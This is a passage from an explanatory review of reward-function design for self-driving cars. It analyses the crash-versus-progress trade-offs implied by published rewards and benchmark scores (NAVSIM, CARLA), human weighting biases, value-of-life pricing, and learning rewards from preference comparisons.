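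Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for this purpose depends on how well the car currently drives, whereas the reward function should describe the task, which does not change as the car improves. They suggest starting with a better policy, or using a small penalty at first and raising it to its true value by the end of training. In the example, a car that succeeds on nine trips in ten will still choose to drive with a penalty of up to 950, so the designer could raise c that far.

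This reply shows that a small crash penalty can be a temporary training aid, but not that the gradual method works well enough for driving. The audit lists that demonstration as future work. The defence also fits the published papers poorly. If the low penalties were meant only as an aid, one would expect the papers to state the true penalty separately. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used rewards meant to guide learning, and none of the eight separated these from the true reward.

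### Rewards for a style of driving

Adding such guidance is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used it and thought two more were arguable. The papers rewarded cars for overtaking, keeping the steering straight, staying in the middle of the lane, or not changing lanes. These habits often go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

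A shaping term therefore adds an exchange rate that nobody wants for its own sake. A passenger may gain overall when a car gives up some comfort to save time, because she cares about both, but nobody gains when it gives up safety to stay centred in its lane. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged, but none of the eight papers offered such a guarantee. The racing-game paper did note that its cars took poor lines through bends because they were rewarded for staying in the middle of the track.

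The audit also asked how researchers chose their weights. All eight author teams that described their process had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive, changed the weights or attributes, and repeated this until satisfied. A later controlled study tested this method.

Trial and error fits the weights to one learning program and one length of training. A designer might double the weight on progress because one program learns slowly, and the doubled weight would remain when someone trains a better program for longer. Trial and error also gives the program used for tuning an unfair advantage in later comparisons. Knox and colleagues accept it when designers are tuning a separate shaping reward, or when watching the car changes their minds about what they want from it.

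This finding complicates the contrast between weights and comparisons. The eight teams were already judging drives by eye and adjusting the weights to match, much as a learning program does with recorded comparisons, yet their weights still implied absurd crash rates. A person watching a simulated car can see that it wobbles or drives too slowly, but not whether its reward function implies an acceptable crash rate of one per kilometre or one per million kilometres.

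### Later reviews and a newer reward function

Reviews since the audit have mostly recorded which terms researchers put into their reward functions. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications that leave out comfort and two that penalise hard braking, which may discourage a car from braking when it needs to. None of the reward functions they reviewed adapted to the driving context or accounted for costs such as fuel.

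*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed around 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator. About 70 of these penalised collisions, about 20 penalised steering and only four penalised jerk. These counts show which attributes researchers considered, but not how they weighted them against each other, because a paper that subtracts 0.00002 for a collision counts the same as one that subtracts a million.

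The survey also lists 11 papers that end a simulated drive when the car stays still for too long. This time limit can change the indifference point even if the weights stay the same. If a car loses 0.1 points for every second it waits, staying parked loses it 1 point under a 10-second limit and 12 points under a 2-minute limit, so the longer limit makes a risky drive more attractive relative to parking.

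Abouelazm and colleagues found only one method in the literature for validating reward functions, the set of eight sanity checks, and they consider it hard to apply. For example, they say that checking by hand whether a reward function accidentally encourages bad behaviour is impractical for a task as complex as driving. They suggest that software could search for dangerous scenarios instead. Their objection is fair for the search for loopholes, but it doesn't apply to the parked-car test, which compares two returns, or to the indifference point, which takes three returns and a line of algebra.

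A year later, Abouelazm and colleagues designed their hierarchical reward function partly in response to the audit, but they did not report the function's indifference point. They chose the weight of 50 on crashes and arrivals by trial and error, although the weights on the lower levels follow from the hierarchy. They also removed any penalty for running out of time, so a car loses less by waiting.

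Their published numbers are enough to try the parked-car test. At its desired speed of 4 m/s, the car earns 0.67 points per step for progress, and a crash at that speed loses it 41.7. A stationary car loses 0.125 points per step for being slower than desired. Suppose a successful drive takes N steps, one car crashes halfway through, and another stays parked for all N steps. Leaving aside the extra penalty for risk just before impact, the crashing car scores 0.33N − 41.7 and the parked car scores −0.125N, so the crashing car scores higher once N exceeds 91. That is a drive of about nine seconds if the car chooses an action ten times a second, or a minute and a half if it chooses once a second.

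The new reward function reduced collisions, but the trained cars still crashed on 19.6% of drives in light traffic and 38.8% in the heaviest. The reward function may not have caused all of these crashes, since a learning program can perform badly even when its reward function is sound. The indifference point is useful here because it assesses the reward function without involving the learning program.

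### NAVSIM's exchange rates

Benchmark scores contain weights too. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, gives a planner the camera images from a scene and asks for a trajectory covering the next few seconds. It then checks that trajectory against the recorded traffic, which does not react to the car. Its first version combines the checks like this:

score = no collision × on drivable area × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

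The first two terms set the whole score to zero if the car hits another road user or leaves the drivable area. The time-to-collision term, which checks whether the car comes too close to a crash, is pass-or-fail, as is the comfort term. Progress runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the car gets relative to a rule-based planner with complete information about the scene (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026, *Driving on Registers*).

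Failing the comfort check lowers the score by 2/12, the same as losing 40% of progress. A near miss lowers it by 5/12, the same as making no progress and two and a half times as much as failing the comfort check.

The second version has four gates, adding driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights:

score = no collision × on drivable area × right direction × traffic lights × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × history comfort + 2 × extended comfort) / 16

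History comfort checks whether the planned motion follows smoothly from the car's recent motion, and extended comfort checks whether successive plans agree with each other. Version 2 also waives a check when the human driver in the recording failed it. These are the points, out of 100, that an otherwise perfect trajectory would lose:

| Failure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits another road user | 100 | 100 |
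| Runs a red light | 0 | 100 |
| Near miss | 41.7 | 31.3 |
| Loses 10% of progress | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Fails one comfort check | 16.7 | 12.5 |

In version 2, failing one comfort check still lowers the score as much as losing 40% of progress. But a rough trajectory can now fail both checks, which lowers it as much as losing 80%.

NAVSIM passes the parked-car test, because a crash scores 0 and a stationary car that avoids near misses and stays comfortable scores 7/12, or 58.3 points. But suppose a planner can raise its progress from 80% to 90% by taking a slightly riskier line. If it avoids a crash, its version 1 score rises from 91.7 to 95.8, so a planner that maximises its expected score would accept an added crash risk of up to 4.3%. In version 2 the limit is 3.2%. Both limits are far too high for a risk taken every few seconds on a real road.

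This might be tolerable if the benchmark only ranked finished planners, but researchers now train planners on the score itself, which in effect makes the benchmark's weights the planner's reward function. *Vault* (Xing, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that generates many trajectories during training, keeps those that receive the maximum score, and learns to produce more like them. When driving, it predicts the score of each candidate and chooses the highest.

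On version 1, the human drivers in the recordings score 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and time to collision, 87.5 for progress and 99.9 for comfort. Their total score is 94.8, and they lose nearly all of the missing 5.2 points for making less progress than the reference planner. Vault scores 92.9 for progress and 99.0 for comfort, which means it fails the comfort check in about 1% of scenes, compared with 0.1% for the humans. Under the formula's weights, Vault's extra progress adds about 2.3 points and its extra discomfort subtracts 0.15. Its total is still slightly lower than the humans', at 94.6, so it must lose about 2.3 points for collisions, near misses and leaving the drivable area.

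Planners can reach the same total score in different ways, and a passenger might care about the difference. One version of the planner built by Kirby and colleagues also scores 94.6, with perfect comfort and 91.6 for progress. The rule-based planner in the same comparison fails the comfort check in about 13% of scenes but loses only 2.2 points for it.

Kirby and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Their planner predicts each part of the score separately, so an operator can change the weights after training, for example to favour comfort over progress. The operator still has to choose those weights, and the comfort check still uses the benchmark's threshold.

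Small score differences between planners also call for caution because corrections to the benchmark software can change the scores. Xing and colleagues report that Vault scored 88.3 with the original version 2 software and 91.2 after the benchmark's maintainers corrected how the software used the human recordings. The driving did not improve between the two scores. On version 1, Vault led its closest listed competitor by 0.1 points.

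### The CARLA driving score

On the CARLA simulator's public leaderboard, cars drive long routes and are scored on how much of each they complete. Until a recent change, the driving score for a route was the percentage completed multiplied by a factor for every infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign.

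Hitting a pedestrian lowers the score as much as completing only half the route, and slightly less than running four stop signs. The score has no term for comfort. It also fails the parked-car test, because a car that never moves completes 0% of the route and scores 0, while a car that drives half the route and hits a vehicle scores 50 × 0.6 = 30.

Knox and colleagues found a further problem with counting the percentage of a trip completed when they tried to write their own progress attribute. A taxi that always stops halfway and a taxi that cancels half its trips but completes the rest both average 50%. The researchers would much rather use the second taxi, since a passenger left halfway may be worse off than one who never set out.

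Multiplying the factors meant that a poor driver could raise its score by stopping early. Suppose a car hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10 km route. If it drives the whole way, it scores 100 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6. If it stops after 2 km, it scores 20 × 0.6² = 7.2, about 12 times as much.

Version 2.1 of the leaderboard replaced the product with

penalty factor = 1 / (1 + sum of infraction coefficients)

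where the coefficients include 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.25 for a stop sign. A first infraction costs about the same as before: one pedestrian still halves the score, and one vehicle multiplies it by 0.59. But the car with ten collisions now scores 100/8 = 12.5 for finishing the route and 8.3 for stopping after 2 km, so it does better to continue.

The repair also changed how much each infraction lowers the score. Under the old rule, every collision with a vehicle removed 40% of the remaining score. Under the new one, the first removes 41% and the tenth only about 9%, so the penalty does little to discourage another collision after the first nine. Running four stop signs now lowers the score exactly as much as hitting one pedestrian.

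### Where the numbers come from

NAVSIM took its weights of 5, 5 and 2 from nuPlan, an earlier planning benchmark, which also gave a weight of 4 to keeping within the speed limit. NAVSIM's documentation lists the weights but does not derive them. CARLA's documentation lists infractions in order of severity, which explains why hitting a pedestrian is penalized more than running a stop sign, but not why it should count four times as much. Neither benchmark derives its numbers from passengers' choices or from prices. Both sets of weights are conventions. They are useful for comparing planners as long as everyone uses the same ones, but that is no reason to think a passenger would accept the trade-offs.

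*WOD-E2E* (2025), a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, criticized scores like NAVSIM's because conventions written for ordinary traffic can give badly wrong results in an emergency. The paper introduced a dataset of rare and difficult driving situations, with trajectories scored by human raters.

For example, suppose a child runs into the road and the car can avoid her only by swerving onto the verge. The formula gives swerving a score of 0, the same as hitting the child, because the car leaves the drivable area. Version 2 waives the drivable-area check if the human driver in the recording also left the road, but if that driver avoided the child in some other way, swerving and hitting her both still score 0.

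## Experiments and surveys in which people state weights or make choices

A published reward function does not show what its author intended, so the audits cannot determine whether its odd trade-offs were mistakes. Researchers can test for such mistakes by giving all participants the same goal and checking whether the reward functions they write lead to it.

### Thirty designers with a known goal

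Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), studied reward design with 30 people from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, seven were advanced undergraduates, and all had either used reinforcement learning in research or passed a class that covered it in depth. Each had an hour, and the ten best results earned a bonus. Three of the researchers also worked on the audit of driving rewards, so this study is not an independent check on that audit.

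Participants trained an agent, a simple program that moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The goal was to keep it fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four numeric rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows a correct answer and two participants' answers.

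| State of the agent | Correct reward | Participant 25 | Participant 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Participant 25 gave the best state the highest reward and the worst state the lowest, but the agent still earns the most by standing at the water and drinking until time runs out. It collects 0.3 for every step it spends beside the water without being thirsty. When the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids, the agent gets there without becoming thirsty only about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Participant 23's numbers work when food and water are in neighbouring corners, but produce a similar failure when they are in opposite corners.

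Fifty-three percent of participants submitted a reward function that did not encode the task. The standard was strict, because a reward function had to work wherever the food and water were. In the easier layouts, 83% of them worked. The check also used the discount factor each participant chose, so poor choices there may explain some failures.

Booth and colleagues recorded what participants said as they worked. Most (83%) set the numbers by judging how good each state was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. People designing driving rewards can also overlook this accumulation. In CIRL's reward, for example, the points for speed soon add up to more than the crash penalty.

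Although every available algorithm could learn from the correct reward in the table, 97% of participants also complicated the task by adding rewards for intermediate steps such as drinking. Participants tested about four reward functions each, often by trial and error. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

The study also tested whether trial and error fits a reward function to one learning program, as the audit had warned. The researchers used three standard algorithms to train new agents on every reward function a participant had tried. Of 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a function that did clearly better with at least one of the algorithms. In one case, agents trained with an algorithm called DDQN stayed fed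 for 138,092 of a million steps using the discarded function and 1,031 using the submitted one.

That percentage shows that the reward functions transferred badly to other learning programs, but participants may still have chosen well for their own. The researchers ignored the algorithm and settings that each participant had submitted. With four functions per person and three algorithms, a discarded function also had many chances to outperform the chosen one under at least one algorithm.

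A larger computer experiment gives firmer evidence of the same problem. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them performed, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 when they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate. So a reward function may look good after weeks of tuning because of the settings used.

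These results all come from one toy task, which the researchers could use because its true goal is easy to write down. Participants did not have to decide how much food was worth how much water, so their errors differ from setting too small a penalty for a crash. They also did not judge pairs of trajectories, so the study does not test the case for comparisons. It does suggest that comparisons could have one advantage, which is that people would judge the whole run. A person who watched one agent drink for 200 steps and another eat for 100 could easily say which had met the goal.

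### Importance without a range

An engineer who weighs comfort against delay has no given goal to reproduce, and has to say how important each one is. Decision analysts, who help companies and governments with choices of this kind, have studied such statements for decades. They usually write the score as

score = w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂

where v₁ and v₂ run from 0 for the worst outcome on offer to 1 for the best. The weight w₁ therefore covers the whole range of its attribute. Dividing it by that range gives the weight per minute or per hard manoeuvre, which is what sets the exchange rate.

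Suppose a passenger says time and comfort are equally important to her. If the available drives differ by up to 10 minutes and up to 10 hard manoeuvres, equal weights mean she would accept one minute of delay to avoid one hard manoeuvre. If the drives differ by up to 30 minutes and still by up to 10 hard manoeuvres, equal weights mean she would accept three minutes of delay per manoeuvre. To keep the exchange rate at one minute, she would then have to give time three times as much weight as comfort.

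Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber (1993) varied the ranges of attributes and found that people barely adjusted the weights they stated. People seem to rely on a general idea of how important an attribute is and take little account of how much of it is at stake.

This matters most for crashes, where the possible ranges differ enormously. The statement "safety is five times as important as time" can be expressed as a weight of 100 for safety and 20 for time. If delays vary by up to 20 minutes, each minute then has a weight of 1. If the safety attribute runs from no crash to a certain crash, then c = 100 and a crash counts as much as 100 minutes of delay, the same exchange rate as in the lorry example. If it runs from a crash risk of one in a million to ten in a million, then c = 100/0.000009, or about 11 million, and a crash counts as much as about 21 years of delay.

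Engineers often record collisions as 0 or 1 and then choose a weight that looks large next to the others. The range effect may therefore explain some of the tiny crash penalties in published rewards, although von Nitzsch and Weber did not study reward designers.

### Splitting an objective

Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt (1988) found that people give an objective more total weight when they see it split into several attributes than when they see it as a whole. For example, a person might give comfort 20 points out of 100 as a single item, but give braking, cornering and jerk 10 points each, for a total of 30, even though her view of comfort has not changed.

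In a driving reward that simply adds its terms, splitting comfort into more terms automatically raises its total weight, because each new term brings its own weight. NAVSIM's second version added another comfort check at the same weight as the first, which raised comfort's share of the weighted average from 17% to 25%. Its designers may have wanted comfort to count for more, but the extra check would have raised its share even if they hadn't.

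### Swing weighting

The standard remedy for the range problem is swing weighting, in which the analyst asks how much a particular improvement in comfort would matter, rather than how important comfort is.

The analyst first sets the range of each attribute: a delay of 0 to 20 minutes, 0 to 10 hard manoeuvres, and a crash risk of one to ten in a million. She then describes a drive that is worst on all three and asks the passenger which attribute he would move, or swing, from worst to best if he could change only one. He picks the delay, which gets 100 points. He then scores the other two swings relative to it, giving 60 points to removing all ten hard manoeuvres and 40 to cutting the crash risk.

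The analyst divides each score by its range. Delay has a weight of 100/20 = 5 per minute and hard manoeuvres have a weight of 60/10 = 6 each, so the person who gave the scores would accept 1.2 minutes of delay to avoid one hard manoeuvre. A crash has a weight of 40/0.000009, or about 4.4 million, which is equivalent to 889,000 minutes (roughly 20 months) of delay. He gave safety the lowest score, yet the crash penalty is thousands of times higher than the one an engineer gets by setting c = 100.

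Swing weighting states the range in the question, so a weight at least refers to a definite change. The analyst can also tell the passenger what exchange rates his weights imply and ask whether he would really accept 12 minutes of delay to avoid ten hard manoeuvres. Gregory Fischer (1995) found that stated weights respond better to ranges the more explicitly the questions ask about trade-offs. Answering such explicit questions is much like comparing two drives, except that the drives are imaginary and the passenger supplies numbers.

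The method does not prevent splitting. It also depends on the passenger's ability to feel the difference between small risks. If the worst crash risk had been a hundred in a million instead of ten, and he had still given that swing 40 points, the crash penalty would have fallen to about 81,000 minutes, or eight weeks.

In a 1993 survey, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People were apparently expressing how they felt about dying birds, with little regard for the number. Similarly, people may see a drop in risk from ten in a million to one in a million simply as "safer".

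### Choosing and matching

The evidence so far is against stated weights, but people's choices also depend on the form of the question. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, 1988) told people that about 600 people died each year on Israel's roads and described two programmes that would reduce the number.

| Programme | Deaths per year | Cost per year |
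|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

One group chose between the programmes, and about two-thirds preferred X. Another group saw the same table without the cost of X and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally good, a procedure called matching. More than 90% wrote less than $55 million, the actual cost of X, which implies that they thought X was not worth its cost and should prefer Y.

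The two answers imply different values for a life. Programme X saves 70 more people than Y and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 for each extra life. A person who chooses X values a life at that much or more, while a person who writes $40 million as X's cost values it at ($40 million − $12 million)/70, or $400,000. Most of the people who chose valued a life at $614,000 or more, and nearly all of those who matched valued it at less. A government following public opinion would fund a different programme depending on which survey it used.

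The same pattern appears when no lives are at stake. In another of the problems, people chose between two candidates for a production engineer's job, knowing that technical knowledge mattered more for the job than human relations. About two-thirds chose the candidate with better technical knowledge, but other people's matching answers favoured that candidate only about a third of the time. In an earlier experiment, Paul Slovic (1975) had people adjust pairs of options until the two were equally good and later choose between them. The choices should have split evenly if the options were really equal, but people tended to choose the option that was better on the more important attribute.

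Tversky and colleagues call this the prominence effect, meaning that the more important attribute counts for more in choices than in matching. They attribute it to the different kinds of thinking the two tasks require. People can choose without arithmetic by taking the option that is better on the more important attribute, and "it saves more lives" is an easy reason to give. To fill in a missing cost, they have to say how much money balances 70 lives, so they must consider the size of both differences.

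Matching also distorts answers. When the answer has to be in dollars, people pay more attention to information that is already in dollars, an effect psychologists call scale compatibility. Some people may also apply a simple rule of thumb. Programme Y saves 30 people for $12 million, or $400,000 each, and applying that price to the 100 people saved by X gives $40 million without any thought about what a life is worth. The gap between the two groups therefore doesn't show that matching is more accurate than choosing.

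The same effect could change a car's reward function. Suppose passengers compare pairs of drives with the crash risks written beside them. In each pair, one drive takes four minutes longer but has a crash risk lower by one in a million. A passenger who always chooses the safer drive appears to value avoiding a crash at more than 4 million minutes. If she chooses it simply because safety comes first, she would also choose it if it took 40 minutes longer, and the researcher would then put the value at more than 40 million minutes. Because her rule ignores the size of the differences, the crash penalty depends on which pairs the researcher shows.

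A weighted sum does not include that rule. It applies the same exchange rate to large and small differences, and Tversky and colleagues found that the relative weight of two attributes changes with the task. Comparisons therefore measure preferences under one procedure. They avoid the range and splitting effects of putting numbers on importance, but introduce a bias towards the attribute that people consider most important. In driving that is usually safety, so the bias would at least counteract the tiny crash penalties in published rewards, if people can see which drive is safer.

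Choosing between drives in a survey resembles a planner's task of selecting one drive from several, which is a possible reason to trust choices more than stated weights. But a planner selects thousands of times a day and its small risks accumulate, whereas a person who picks the safer drive in a survey gives up four imaginary minutes once. A sensible precaution is to use both procedures and compare the resulting crash penalties. Similar penalties give the designer some reason for confidence, while a tenfold difference shows her how uncertain the penalty is.

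### Prices from choice surveys

Transport economists were using choices to measure how much of one thing people will give up for another long before engineers used them to train cars. In a typical survey, people choose between trips that differ in price, duration and sometimes risk. The researchers vary these independently, so that the faster trip is not always the more expensive one. They then use the answers to fit a logistic model that gives each trip a score, and the larger the difference between two scores, the more predictable the choice.

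Suppose the fitted score is

score = −0.1 × dollars − 0.03 × minutes − 1.2 × risk

where risk is the number of chances in a million of dying on the trip. A minute lowers the score as much as 0.03/0.1 = 30 cents does, so the value of travel time is 30 cents a minute, or $18 an hour. One chance in a million of dying lowers it as much as 1.2/0.1 = $12 does. A million people who each pay $12 to remove that risk pay $12 million in total and expect to prevent one death. This total is called the value of a statistical life.

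Dividing the risk coefficient by the time coefficient gives the exchange rate between risk and time for driving, without converting either to money. Here it is 1.2/0.03 = 40 minutes for each one-in-a-million risk.

Economists can also infer weights from decisions with real consequences. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that people weigh the risk of injury and death in private decisions such as taking a job or buying a product. The department draws on wage studies to set its value of a statistical life. If a job kills one more worker in 10,000 each year than a safer job and pays $1,370 more a year, 10,000 workers together receive an extra $13.7 million for one additional expected death.

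Taking a job is still a choice, and the prominence effect may influence it too. But workers receive the money and face the risk, rather than only answering a questionnaire. The results may still mislead, because workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, some have few alternatives, and people who take dangerous work may mind danger less than others do.

### How many hours equal one death

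The department's current figures are in USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a presentation for applicants for federal road and freight grants. It values an hour of a person's travel time at $21.80 and a statistical life at $13.7 million, both in 2024 dollars. Dividing one by the other gives

13,700,000 / 21.80 ≈ 628,000 hours

so the department treats one death as equal to 628,000 hours of travel, or about 72 years on the road, day and night. On the same figures, one chance in a million of dying is worth about 38 minutes.

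The number of travel hours equal in value to one death depends on the kind of trip. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists the federal value of personal travel time as $28.20 an hour between cities and $21.80 an hour for local trips. At the intercity value, a death equals about 486,000 hours, or 55 years. The values for a death and an hour should also come from the same year. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which USDOT updates for prices and real incomes, gives $14.2 million per death for 2025. Dividing that by the 2024 value of an hour would add about 23,000 hours to the local-trip figure only because the years differ.

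For the car behind the slow lorry, the local figures imply that a fatal crash is as bad as losing about 38 million minutes. Overtaking was worth 1.5 minutes after subtracting the discomfort, so the car should overtake only if the added risk of a death is below about one in 25 million. The earlier estimate of one in 15 million used the department's 2020 value of a life and assumed that a minute was worth 50 cents.

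These prices also give a far more cautious indifference point than the audited rewards do. Suppose a trip is worth $1 per kilometre to the passenger after all other costs. Dividing the crash penalty by the reward per kilometre, as in the audit, gives an indifference point of 13.7 million kilometres per fatal crash. The most cautious reward function in the audit was indifferent at about one kilometre per crash of any kind. The $1 figure is an assumption, but changing it by a factor of ten would not close that gap.

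### A driving reward in money

Knox and colleagues propose stating the whole reward in money. A drive's return would be the change it causes in expected net profit, summed over everyone with a stake in the drive. Outcomes without a market price would be valued at what people are willing to pay for them. Knox and colleagues knew of no earlier work that used such a reward for self-driving cars, although reinforcement learning for stock trading commonly uses money as the reward.

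Governments already compare delay and safety in road projects by putting a price on each. The USDOT presentation gives the example of a railway crossing where 1,000 cars a day wait for two minutes and seven people have died in ten years. With an average of 1.52 people in each car, a bridge would save travel time worth $403,155 a year. It would also prevent 0.7 deaths a year, worth $9.59 million. The prices determine how much safety counts relative to delay, so nobody has to choose that weight separately, and anyone who disagrees can dispute a particular price.

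Monetary values can also distinguish between outcomes that a single crash penalty treats alike. The department publishes values for injuries of different severity, so a bruise need not count the same as a death. Comfort is harder to price, because the recommended prices for journey quality and comfort that the presentation refers to apply to improvements for pedestrians, cyclists and users of public transport. A designer who wants a price for a hard acceleration would have to run a choice survey, ideally in a moving car.

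Knox and colleagues also had difficulty with other attributes. Breaking a traffic law, for example, can lead to a fine, hours lost in court or time in prison, which have no obvious common unit. For the passenger's experience, they suggest that ratings after a ride may be less useful than observing whether the passenger uses the service again. That choice involves real money, but it depends on the fare and waiting time as well as the ride.

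A price list also reflects political decisions. In May 2025 the department stopped recommending a price for carbon dioxide emissions, in line with an executive order. A reward function that took its prices from this list would give carbon dioxide a weight of zero. This would be easy to miss because an attribute without a price does not appear in the sum.

#### Hypothetical answers

Where no market exists, willingness to pay has to be estimated from surveys, and respondents don't actually pay the amounts they name. Asking them to choose between trips reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the trips are imaginary too. Answers about safety are also insensitive to the size of the benefit, as in the bird survey. Suppose a person would pay $10 for a device that lowers her risk of dying by one in a million, and the same $10 for one that lowers it by ten in a million. Her first answer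 implies a value of life of $10 million, and her second implies $1 million. A designer could therefore give safety ten times the weight by using the first question instead of the second.

#### Income

USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* values an hour of travel time as a percentage of hourly income, with different percentages for different kinds of travel. A public agency can apply a national average income to everyone, but a taxi company that knows its customers could use their actual incomes, and might well want to, because wealthier customers will pay more for a quicker ride.

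Suppose a company values passengers' time by their income. For a passenger whose hour is worth $43.60, twice the standard figure, it keeps the value of a life at $13.7 million. A death then equals 314,000 hours of her time, and the car accepts twice as much risk for each minute saved. Doubling the value of her life as well would restore the standard trade-off, but the company would then need a value for pedestrians' lives. If that also depended on income, the car would take more risks in poor neighbourhoods. The US Department of Transportation avoids this by using one value of life for everybody, a decision about fairness that a survey of willingness to pay could not have produced.

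#### Risk to people outside the car

Wage studies and most surveys measure what people want in return for accepting a risk to themselves, but an oncoming driver has not agreed to the risk. Including him in the sum, as Knox and colleagues propose, is a large improvement on rewards that treat all crashes alike, but it doesn't allow him to refuse the risk.

Suppose overtaking the lorry adds a one in 30 million chance of killing someone, and half of that risk falls on the oncoming driver. At the department's prices, the risk costs 46 cents. The passenger saves 1.5 minutes, worth 55 cents, so the total is positive and the car overtakes. The oncoming driver bears 23 cents' worth of the risk and gains nothing. Overtaking still passes what economists call the Kaldor–Hicks test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

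Because the department's time values are per person, a manoeuvre that saves time for four people counts for four times as much as one that saves the same time for a driver alone. The total can therefore favour a higher risk to the oncoming driver when the car is full. Drivers of full cars do not normally claim a right to endanger others more, and a legal limit on the risk to people outside the car would prevent this. Such a limit is not weighed against time saved, and a survey of passengers would be an odd way to set it, since passengers benefit from a high limit.

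## How weights are inferred from comparisons, and what they leave open

The logistic model that transport economists fit to choice surveys is also the standard way to turn comparisons of drives into a reward function. Machine-learning researchers call it the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each trajectory a return G and assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the trajectory with the higher return:

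P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B))))

If the two returns are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 5 to more than 99%.

### Working back from choices to weights

Suppose the return is −a × minutes − b × harsh brakes, and raters compare two pairs of drives. In the first pair, the quicker drive saves one minute but brakes harshly one more time. Raters split evenly, so the returns are equal and a − b = 0. In the second pair, the quicker drive saves two minutes, again with one more harsh brake, and 73% of raters choose it. Its return must be higher by 1, so 2a − b = 1. The only weights that satisfy both equations are a = 1 and b = 1.

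A third pair can test the result. A trip that saves three minutes but adds one harsh brake has a lead of 2, so 88% of raters should choose it. If only 75% do, either the weighted sum or the logistic curve is wrong.

With many pairs, no weights match every percentage exactly, so software looks for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. It does this by minimising the sum of −log P over all the answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, notes that this is logistic regression on differences in reward.

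When weights are inferred from comparisons, their overall size measures how consistently the raters answer. It had no such meaning when an engineer wrote the weights by hand. Multiplying both weights by ten still leaves the car's decisions unchanged, but it raises the predicted chance that a rater prefers the drive that saves two minutes from 73% to 99.995%.

### Neural networks and direct preference optimisation

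A neural network can calculate the reward at each step in place of a weighted sum, so nobody has to list attributes. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from simulated robots and Atari video games. A typical answer took three to five seconds. One program adjusted the network to fit the answers while another trained the policy to earn more predicted reward, which produced new clips to compare. With about an hour of feedback, the method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip and a car in a video game to keep pace with the traffic.

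Many later systems, mostly language models, follow the same two steps. They first fit a reward to comparisons and then train a policy to maximise it, with a penalty for moving too far from the policy they started with. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the solution to the second step:

π(A) is proportional to π₀(A) × exp(G(A)/τ)

Here π₀(A) is the probability that the starting policy produces trajectory A, π(A) is the probability after training, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a planner initially chooses a quick drive 20% of the time and a gentle one 80% of the time, and 73% of raters prefer the quick one. Training raises the quick drive's share to 40% with τ = 1 and to 99.98% with τ = 0.1.

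Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two steps. Rearranging the solution gives the return in terms of the policy:

G(A) = τ × log(π(A)/π₀(A)) + a constant

*One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) substitutes this expression for G in the Bradley–Terry formula. The constant is the same for both trajectories, so it cancels, and the probability that raters prefer A to B depends only on the policy. A program can therefore adjust the policy until it predicts the raters' answers, without fitting a separate reward.

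A car trained this way still ranks trajectories by a single score, because τ × log(π(A)/π₀(A)) gives every trajectory a number. The score still implies exchange rates between speed, comfort and safety, but an auditor can't read them from a list of weights and would have to work them out from the probabilities of many different drives.

### What the designer still chooses

When weights are inferred from comparisons, people don't have to choose numbers, and the weights adjust automatically to the units. If the designer measures time in seconds instead of minutes, a fitted weight of 1 on time becomes 1/60, and every prediction stays the same.

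The designer still has to decide what the reward can depend on. In their audit of driving rewards, Knox and colleagues split the design of a driving score into two tasks: identifying and measuring every attribute that matters, and combining them into one number. Comparisons help only with the second. If raters dislike a swaying car and the reward has no attribute for sway, the fitted weights may penalize speed instead, because fast drives sway more. A neural network doesn't need a list of attributes, but it can learn only from its input data, and a video clip doesn't contain the motion a passenger would feel.

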